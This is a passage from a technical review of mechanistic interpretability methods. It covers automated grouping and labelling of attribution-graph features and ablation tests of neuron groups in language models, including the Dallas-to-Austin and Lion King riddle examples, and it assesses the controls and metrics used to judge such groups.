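The method was tested on 50 questions about state capitals and compared with three simpler methods that join the two lists end to end.

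| Method | Opposite pairs, 16 groups | Opposite pairs, 64 groups | Silhouette, 16 groups | Silhouette, 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ADAG* | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| K-means | 14.4% | 10.3% | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| Ward | 14.6% | 12.4% | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Spectral, joined lists | 20.2% | 22.5% | −0.17 | −0.18 |

The columns for opposite pairs give the share of pairs within a group whose effects on the output have opposite signs for every candidate. The improvement on this measure is very large, but the measure is lenient. Two neurons that have opposite effects on "Austin" and three other candidates don't count as opposed if both slightly promote "The". The true amount of conflict inside the groups is therefore probably higher than 0.1%.

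The silhouette score compares how close each neuron is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means the groups are clearly separated, and 0 means a typical neuron is about equally close to both. At 0.07 or even 0.19, many neurons could just as well belong to a neighbouring group. Human annotators had the same problem with the fourth "digital" feature, which they narrowly left out of the "Digital" group. The program decides such cases consistently, but its groups are no more natural than the ones people choose.

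The researchers also had to choose between their own standards. One variant of the method reached a silhouette score of 0.27 at 64 groups, but its groups were much less even in size and 5.2% of its pairs were opposed. Another variant kept the harmonic mean and changed only a technical step in the clustering, which raised the share of opposed pairs at 64 groups from 0.0% to 11.7%. The researchers preferred balanced groups with few opposed pairs. That is sensible for steering the groups, but a model's mechanisms may not come in similar sizes.

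They also set the number of groups by hand, using 64 for the capitals questions and 256 for addition. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares its groups with random ones because the field has no standard clustering method to use as a baseline.

### One box for Dallas and Texas

Of the 64 groups, 25 appear in the results for the Dallas question. Eleven of these are labelled as inhibitory, such as "not[southern capitals]". Few hand-made diagrams devote this much space to features that inhibit an answer.

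The researchers set each group to zero in turn. With no group zeroed, Llama answered "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Zeroing "capital city first token" made it answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability. Zeroing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, presumably as the start of "Oklahoma City". Zeroing "not[southern capitals]" raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Zeroing any one of the other 22 groups left "Austin" between 87.9% and 96.9%.

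A label that begins with "not" needn't mean that the group works against this particular answer. Removing the 11 groups with inhibitory labels one at a time raised the probability of "Austin" in five cases, left it unchanged in three and lowered it slightly in three. For example, a group that lowers the scores of all the candidate words by the same amount doesn't change their probabilities.

Some of the competition matters more on other prompts. On the question whose answer is Atlanta, Llama favours "Georgia" by about 63% to 34%, judging from the interventions that changed little. Removing a group called "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead by 44% to 34%. Removing the same group had almost no effect on the Dallas question, so an analyst who studied only that question would have had little reason to include the group.

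The researchers say that these results match their hand-made circuit. The intervention results do, but the diagram doesn't show the step from Dallas to Texas that made the example famous. Only one of the 25 groups, "Dallas Texas", is named after either place, so that step happens inside a single group. The diagram also can't separate the direct path to "Austin" from the path through Texas, since both start from that group.

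The similarity formula makes this merger likely because the program traces each neuron's input all the way back to the words of the prompt. A neuron for Texas that gets its input from neurons for Dallas therefore has much the same input list as they do, with most of the weight on "Dallas". If both kinds of neuron promote "Austin", their output lists match as well. Asking for more groups might separate them, but an analyst who raised the number until "Texas" appeared would be choosing the setting to fit the expected story.

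For the published drawing, the researchers kept only the 50 strongest links and the groups they connect. The complete version, in their appendix, contains many weak groups with labels about other states, such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids". Leaving these out of a drawing about Dallas does no obvious harm, but the same cutoff would remove a path made of many weak links. Readers also can't tell from a fixed number of links how much influence the drawing covers.

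Labelling the groups involves further choices. The researchers tell the labelling model to use one to three distinctive words and to avoid "lookup", "recall" and "mapping" as vague, although an analyst might want exactly those words for the step from a state to its capital. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3 32B, a larger model, one group got the label "Sacramento S-capitals". Removing that group cut "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. The researchers describe it in their text as a broad group for capitals, which fits that result, but someone reading only the label would assume it had nothing to do with Dallas.

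### Asking a language model to sort the features

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu use a simpler method that needs no clustering formula. They trace prompts in Gemma-2-2B and have GPT-5 mini describe each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. Given these descriptions, the prompt and the three most likely next words, GPT-5 mini then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups.

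The written instructions contain many of the decisions that a human annotator would make without stating them. They tell the model to leave out grammatical features and to merge two groups that "tell the same part of the story" if separating them wouldn't help the reader. They also require a group to feel connected to at least one other, "not like an isolated curiosity". These rules produce tidy diagrams, but an unexpected route to the answer may well seem isolated at first and so be left out. To balance this, the instructions protect groups that name a competing answer, such as a different language when the prompt asks about a language.

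The model doesn't receive the layer or position of a feature, or the links between features, so it can identify a feature as being about Texas but can't determine whether that feature lies on the path from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers compared the machine-made groups with human annotations of 15 Gemma graphs. They had a language model describe each group based on its members' descriptions, then ran two tests. In feature detection, a judge model is given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the feature that belongs to the group. In text detection, the judge is given ten text snippets and must pick the five that activate the group's features.

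| Who grouped the features | Feature detection | Text detection | Average number of features grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Language model, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Language model, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The second row is the fairest comparison, since those groups are closest in size to the human ones. The language model did clearly better at feature detection and about equally well at text detection, which uses the original snippets. However, feature detection favours the model, because it formed its groups from the same descriptions that the test uses. The human annotators could also use a feature's links, which the descriptions leave out. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar rankings as judges, but they also read the same descriptions.

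The side-by-side diagrams are more useful for judging what each annotator left out, and they show that automation doesn't always make a diagram simpler. On a French version of the Michael Jordan prompt, the language model found a "say football" group that competes with the output, and the human annotation has no such group. On a French question about the season after spring, the model formed a "say summer" group where the human had a vaguer group for seasons.

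Patel, Zhang and Hu also wrote 100 questions in the style of the Dallas prompt, half about states and half about countries. The language model formed a group for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed the step even though suitable features were present, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no suitable features. Setting the intermediate-step groups to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, so the labels generally identified features that the model being studied uses.

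This is a strong result for a method that costs a few cents per graph, but the instructions suit questions with one hidden place name, because they tell the model to keep intermediate reasoning steps and to prefer proper names such as "California" over general categories. The test also checks only that a group for the step exists, so a graph would pass even if most of the influence on the answer bypassed that step.

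### Coherent groups that explain nothing

The method showed a weakness when the researchers ran it on about 200 addition problems. Earlier work on such problems had found separate routes for the last digit and the rough size of the sum, but only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described any arithmetic mechanism. Nearly two thirds were about the digits or signs on the page, and most of the others were about producing a number of some kind.

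Yet the groups passed the tests easily, scoring 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection across 20 of these graphs. Patel, Zhang and Hu conclude that their scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. For example, a group of features for the digit 4 is coherent but doesn't explain how the model adds.

*ADAG* did better here because it records effects across all 10,000 two-digit problems. In the graph for 18 + 24, one group, labelled "sums near 42", is active mainly when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another is active when the sum is even. Removing the second group raised the probabilities of the odd answers 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%, as expected from its label. But four groups in the same graph share the label "not[correct sums]", and removing or doubling any single group did not change the model's top answer. The method recovers more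 of the structure, but the reader still has to piece together many small contributions.

More basically, the detection scores test only the groups that exist, so they don't penalise omissions. Suppose a diagram has three groups that score 90%, 90% and 60%, for an average of 80%. If the annotator deletes the third group, the average rises to 90%, even if that was the only group showing a second route to the answer.

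Its features would then join the pool of wrong options, because the researchers draw those from the ungrouped features in the same graph. Drawing wrong options this way may also explain part of the rise in feature detection from 80.8% to 93.4% when the language model sorted every feature. The features it left ungrouped were mostly those it had classified as irrelevant to the prompt, which makes the right option easier to spot.

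Similar scores for single features have their own faults. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied a common test in which a language model judges whether marked words in a snippet fit the description of a feature. Across 500 features on Neuronpedia, a rule that only checked whether the middle word was marked scored 0.979, against 0.838 for language models that read the description. The rule scored well because most of the snippets centre on the word that activates the feature most. These results rely on marks that Chen had to reconstruct from the site's code. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that features from models with random weights, which have learned nothing, often scored about as well as features from trained models.

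The same caution applies when machine-written descriptions beat human ones. On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, a language model's descriptions predicted the groups' inputs about as well as an expert's, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. They predicted the groups' effects on the output better, by 0.81 to 0.65. But the researchers took the best of 20 machine-written descriptions for each group. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also made the predictions used to score descriptions on output effects, which may have favoured its own wording. The result shows that a machine can describe a given group well, but the experiment didn't test whether it can choose the right groups.

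Completeness and replacement scores respond to omissions but hardly to grouping, so a grouped graph should come with both these scores and scores that do respond to grouping.

### Routes that disappear before the grouping starts

Neither program can group nodes that have already been pruned from the graph. For the capital questions, Patel, Zhang and Hu pruned each graph until the remaining nodes covered 40% of the influence, half the default in Anthropic's method. This left 40 to 80 nodes. For the comparison with human annotators, they used 70%, which left about 585 features.

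Heavy pruning favours routes that run through a few strong features. Suppose one route supplies 40% of the push towards an answer through four features, another supplies 60% through 60 features, and all 64 features act directly on the output. Each feature on the first route then has an influence of 10%, and each one on the second has 1%. At a threshold of 40%, the program keeps the first four features and stops. The language model would then receive only the smaller route and produce a clean diagram of it.

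Only one of the 100 capital questions lost its intermediate step to pruning, so the low threshold works well for finding a prominent step. It may not work for finding everything else that contributes to the answer.

*ADAG* prunes differently, and effects with opposite signs can cancel before grouping. The program adds up each neuron's effects on the five most likely words and discards the neuron if the total is below 0.5% of those words' combined score. A neuron that adds 2 to "Austin" and takes 2 from "Texas" has a total of zero, so it is discarded even though it would multiply the odds of "Austin" over "Texas" by about 55. The harmonic mean can't prevent this because it is applied after pruning. Tracing the difference between two answers' scores would better show why the model prefers one to the other.

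The groups also depend on the choice of units. When Patel, Zhang and Hu repeated the capital questions with neurons in place of transcoder features, the language model grouped 22% of the neurons, compared with 60% of the features. On a question about Burlington, it formed a "Vermont" group from the features but not from the neurons. A group may therefore be missing because of the units the analyst chose, not because the model being studied lacks that step.

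### What becomes possible

Grouping a graph by language model costs about 5 cents after heavy pruning and about 60 cents for a graph of 585 features. Patel, Zhang and Hu estimate that a researcher would need one to two hours per graph. Annotating 1,000 heavily pruned graphs would therefore cost about $50 with a model, instead of taking a researcher 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The clustering method scales too. Its developers traced all 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four graphics processors. Someone still has to design and interpret the experiments that test a group.

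This speed can help researchers look for mechanisms that nobody expected. Patel, Zhang and Hu annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished snippets from Wikipedia, and another language model rated the graphs for signs of hidden steps, competing routes and other surprises. The researchers read the ten most promising and found two interesting ones.

In one example, the text was "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", and Gemma continued it with "Animated". The graph had separate groups for animation, documentaries and other kinds of film, which matched the award categories among the likely next words. The model seems to promote several categories at once, and a story that followed only "Animated" would leave that out. In the other example, the text described a highway that begins to follow "the North". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned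 water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

Both are leads rather than findings. Groups for several categories are roughly what one would expect when several categories are likely, and they don't explain why "Animated" ranked highest. The rating model was given only the finished groups and a sample of descriptions, so it couldn't flag a route that pruning or grouping had removed. Nobody read the other 990 graphs, so two out of 1,000 isn't an estimate of how often such mechanisms occur. Reading a random sample of them would give an estimate of how many interesting cases the ratings missed.

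A program also makes it easy to repeat a grouping with one setting changed. An analyst could cluster the Dallas neurons into 32, 64 and 128 groups and report which claims hold at every setting. If Dallas and Texas separate only at 128, the analyst should tell readers. The analyst would also need to repeat the labelling and report which labels hold, since labels can change even when the groups don't. The group "not[southern capitals]" appears elsewhere in the same paper as "not[major capitals]", and "Huntington state names" appears as "West North".

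Readers can dispute the written rules, just as they can dispute the thresholds in probe prompting. Anyone who suspects that the language model is throwing away unexpected routes can delete the rule about isolated curiosities, rerun the same graphs, and test the groups that appear.

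## The Lion King riddle: whether a named group is the only one that works

Analysts usually show that a group matters, however they formed it, by switching it off and seeing whether the answer changes. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the American AI start-up Goodfire, gives an example. The open model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar", the name of the villain in the film *The Lion King*, to a riddle about the Pride Lands, where the film is set. In an attribution graph for this answer, Goodfire found a group of 18 MLP neurons, which it called "Lion King". When Goodfire removed the group, the model answered "Simba", the name of the hero, whose father Scar kills.

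The probability of "Scar" was 24% with the named group removed and 91% with 18 random neurons from the same layers removed instead. The odds of "Scar" were therefore about 32 times lower without the named group than without the random neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, calls this a genuine causal experiment with an appropriate control. But the experiment shows only that the group matters. Goodfire's public account doesn't report why the group has 18 neurons, how the researchers removed them, or what happens if only some are removed.

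The new answer suggests that the group's name is too broad. If the 18 neurons held all the model's information about the film, removing them should have produced a vague answer or a name unrelated to the film. Instead, the model answered with Simba, the film's hero and the intermediate step in the riddle, much as Claude answered "Texas" without its "capital" group. Removing the neurons seems to have disrupted the step from Simba to Scar while leaving the model with information about the film.

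The wider argument of Cammarata's essay, that neurons are far more readable than most researchers believed, doesn't depend on this example. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of its neurons have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. If so, there is a good case for grouping neurons directly, as *ADAG* does, but analysts would still have to find out how much a named group explains.

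### Testing every subset

Yavuz looked for the same effect in three smaller models because Qwen3-32B didn't fit in the available memory. This did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and Yavuz doesn't claim to refute the original result.

The test used 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Each has an intermediate answer, called the bridge, in this case Simba. The models gave nearly all the separate facts correctly but answered only slightly more than half of the combined questions correctly. Their typical mistake was to give the bridge, for instance "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Yavuz kept the questions that each model answered correctly by a reasonable margin. The margin, m₀, is the score of the right answer minus the score of the bridge.

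For each question, Yavuz estimated every neuron's effect on the margin, measured the effects of the 300 most promising neurons one at a time, and chose 12. Six had the largest measured effects, and the other six ranked next by estimated effect. Yavuz then replaced the values of these 12 neurons at the last token of the prompt with their values on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" If this lowers the margin by more than m₀, the bridge moves ahead and the answer flips.

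A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. A group of 18 would have 262,144.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that flip the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Median fewest over all flipped questions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
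| Flipped questions with non-overlapping sets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

When the models wrote out their answers, they began with the bridge on 9, 9 and 8 questions respectively. These counts include "Liverpool, England" as the answer to a question about which country the Beatles' city is in, so a flip doesn't always mean that the model lost the right answer.

The full group was rarely necessary, and in 8 of the 28 flipped questions a single neuron was enough. But the smallest number that suffices reflects only the best of many possible sets. Twelve neurons form 495 sets of four, and most of those could fail even when one succeeds. Yavuz had Qwen write out its answer to the Lion King question with each of four successful four-neuron sets. The answer was "Simba" every time, and all four sets contained the same two neurons.

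The Lion King question is a poor illustration of interchangeable groups. Two non-overlapping sets would need at least 16 neurons in Llama and 14 in Gemma. Yavuz chose only 12, so although the groups were larger than necessary, none could be split into two parts that each worked in these two models. In both models, this question also took more neurons than any other that flipped.

### How confidence makes a group look unique

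Whether non-overlapping sets exist depends partly on how close the model already was to the other answer. Suppose overwriting any of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5, and these effects add up. If the margin starts at 2.8, any six neurons flip the answer, so the 12 can be split into two halves that each suffice. If it starts at 3.2, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven share at least two. An analyst would call a group that flips the answer replaceable in the first case and unique in the second, even though the neurons have the same effects in both.

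The measurements fit this pattern. Non-overlapping sets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, and in 4 of the 13 flipped questions with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and questions with small margins may also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only tentative.

Goodfire's published figures are not enough to tell which side of such a threshold its riddle falls on. With random neurons removed, "Scar" had a probability of 91%, so "Simba" had at most 9%. The margin between them was therefore at least ln(0.91 / 0.09), or about 2.3, but could have been much larger.

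If removing either of two non-overlapping sets changes the answer, the answer depends on something in both. If the sets were backups for each other, removing either one would leave the answer unchanged. Yavuz's overwriting differs slightly from removal because it also adds support for the wrong answer. It typically raised the bridge's score by 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7. Setting a separately chosen group of 12 to zero lowered the right answer's score by 5.4 and raised the bridge's by only 2.7. On a question about the birthplace of the painter of the Mona Lisa, zeroing made Qwen answer "France", which is neither the right answer nor the bridge.

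### Backups, joint requirements and sums

To say what a failed or successful removal means, an analyst has to know how the parts combine. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of three logical gates. In an AND gate, the next component needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one of them is enough. In what they call an ADDER gate, the inputs add up. With two equally important inputs, the next component's effect on the output would be:

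| Gate | Both inputs working | Only one working | Neither working |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A removal test starts with both inputs working and disables one. This clearly changes the output of an AND or ADDER gate but not of an OR gate, so if two routes were each sufficient for "Austin", both would look unnecessary.

Researchers can also work in the other direction by running an altered prompt on which the model fails and restoring one component's activity from the original prompt. Restoring one input is enough to reveal an OR gate, but has no effect on an AND gate whose other input is still missing.

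Most methods for finding circuits rely on removal, so they tend to miss OR gates or recover only part of them. Preferring small circuits makes this worse. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's output needs every link into the AND and ADDER gates, but only one link into each OR gate. An analyst who wants the fewest possible links therefore has a reason to delete the backup links, and the resulting circuit will still reproduce the output. The analyst could detect the omission by removing the whole circuit from the model. If the model still does the task, another route must exist.

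Trying every combination of the 257 influential neurons in the Dallas graph for Llama would find all the backups, but there are about 2 × 10⁷⁷ combinations. Chen and colleagues instead run both removal and restoration tests and compare the results. Links that matter only under removal belong to AND gates, those that matter only under restoration belong to OR gates, and those that matter under both belong to ADDER gates. The comparison can misclassify ADDER gates if one test is more sensitive than the other. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths with different necessary functions.

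Attribution graphs have an advantage over removal tests here because they show both routes when two are active, even if one would have been enough. But a backup that becomes active only after a removal has no node in the original graph. Yavuz cites earlier studies that found such backups. Spare attention heads took over when researchers disabled the usual ones, and later layers compensated for missing earlier layers.

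Within Yavuz's groups of 12, the neurons' effects were mostly additive. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, depending on the model, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had a combined effect that clearly differed from the sum of their separate effects. So the non-overlapping sets probably arise because the summed effects comfortably exceed the margin, and OR gates aren't needed to explain them.

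However, the way Yavuz chose the neurons could have hidden OR gates. If two neurons fully backed each other up, each would have no effect when tested alone. The estimates used to fill the other places on the list have the same weakness, since Chen and colleagues found that estimates of this type miss OR gates completely under removal. Neither neuron would have made the list, so the models may have more redundancy than the 12 neurons show.

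Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report a pattern that fits this possibility. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent related concepts. They conclude that models recall facts through several readable paths. This is more redundancy than Yavuz's small sets suggest, perhaps because a two-step question that a model can barely answer is easier to disrupt than a familiar fact.

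Describing neurons one at a time may also miss what they do in combination. In the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that one can understand part of what a neuron does but doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture. In the article's example, a neuron for pointed objects might serve a quite different purpose when it is active alongside a neuron for socks.

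### A group that passes the random-neuron test

A random control can also make a group look more specific than it is. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two lettered options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". This time the group was the 12 neurons that mattered most when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the margin between the right and wrong letters by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

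The group did well on other checks too. Its neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive. The same subsets had the largest effects when Yavuz reworded the questions, and the group reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions. An analyst could reasonably have labelled the group "capital cities" and published the result.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed, whether the other question had the same correct letter or the opposite one. The neurons' activity was nearly constant. A typical value was 2.53, and it typically differed from the average on the other questions by 0.12, or about 5%. Zeroing the neurons removed a signal that the model needs to answer, but Yavuz found no evidence that this signal contained anything about Paris.

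The most important neuron was the same for all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the options. The neurons therefore can't simply be pushing the model towards one letter, because a fixed push towards "A" would help when A was right and hurt when B was right. One possibility is that these neurons strengthen a later comparison between the options, whatever the options are.

The random control misses this because random neurons matter less to the output in general than the chosen ones, and may also carry less information about the question. If zeroing the chosen group has the larger effect, either difference could be the reason. Substituting values from another question keeps the chosen neurons at a normal level of activity and changes only what is specific to the question. Yavuz calls this a content-matched control and recommends using it alongside random neurons.

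The same control gave a more mixed result on the two-step questions. Values from a different two-step question lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92% of its starting size, depending on the model, while values from the matching simple question lowered it by 152% to 189%. So roughly half of the effect came from disturbing the computation, without any information about Simba. These medians are rough, and for Qwen the 95% interval for the 85% figure runs from 2% to 140%. Small models often answer such questions with the bridge anyway, so a general disturbance could bring some of them close to saying "Simba".

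The groups were still specific to their questions. When Yavuz took the 12 neurons chosen for one question and overwrote them on a different question, using values from the second question's simpler version, the margin typically fell by only 9% to 18%. On reworded versions of the original question, the ranking of the 4,095 non-empty subsets by effect barely changed. This is considerably better evidence for a label such as "Lion King" than there was for labelling the capital group "capital cities".

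Goodfire's group may well pass a content-matched test. If its name is accurate, its neurons should be nearly inactive on riddles about other films. Setting them to zero would then be much the same as giving them their values from another riddle, and the problem with the capital group wouldn't arise. Research on a related model makes this plausible. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence when they are unusually active, and that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Someone would still have to check the 18 neurons themselves, and a riddle with the same structure about another film would be enough to start with.

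### When several explanations fit

The question of uniqueness applies to more than groups of neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability can pick out a single explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

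A network could compute XOR in different ways, for example as

(A or B) and not (A and B),

or as

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

These formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. Méloux and colleagues tested just two candidate algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both in the same network. When they changed an intermediate value inside the network, the output changed exactly as each algorithm predicted. Each algorithm also matched the network in several places. When they started from the network rather than from an algorithm, they found many circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, each with several valid interpretations.

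Part of the freedom comes from labelling, since whoever interprets a neuron decides which activity levels count as "true" and which as "false". XOR also has only four possible inputs, so two explanations could disagree on only a few cases. A language model has far more possible inputs, which should rule out many explanations, but it also has far more components for building alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which Yavuz cites, reports structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, including a very small circuit with no indispensable link.

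Having several explanations is not always a problem. Méloux and colleagues count two as incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify in the same way but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A detailed account and a coarse account of one mechanism can both be right. Most of Yavuz's overlapping sets are also compatible. If 12 neurons contribute to a sum, one list of four that can flip the answer doesn't contradict another. Either list is wrong only if someone presents it as the whole mechanism.

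Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations need to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that lets them do so, just as the small hand-made groups were enough to redirect Gemma's answers to "Austin". That is not enough for an auditor who has to say why a model gave an answer, because incompatible explanations could give different reasons to trust it. For that purpose, the researchers discuss stricter standards and using several complementary tests.

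### What small models can show about a large one

Yavuz's results are pilot-scale, with at most 11 questions per model and one random group per question. Every count of necessary neurons is out of the 12 chosen in advance. The interventions also acted only at the last token of the prompt. If a model identifies Simba earlier, while processing "The Lion King", the interventions did not test the neurons that do this at that point.

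The models have between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, while Goodfire's model, Qwen3-32B, has 32 billion. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token to predict text almost as well as they do with all their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model might therefore spread the same answer over more neurons and have more alternatives to any named group. But it might also answer with a larger margin, and in Yavuz's data larger margins went with fewer alternatives. We can't tell from the small models which effect would be stronger in Qwen3-32B.

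Testing all 262,144 subsets of Goodfire's group would take a lot of compute, but a random sample of a few thousand would show roughly how the effect grows with the number of neurons removed. Yavuz suggests publishing the distribution of these effects with any demonstration of this kind, along with the original margin and a content-matched control. For the Lion King riddle, removing the 18 neurons and repeating the search for influential ones would also help. If other neurons could then be used to restore "Scar", they might be a backup that the original graph could not have shown.
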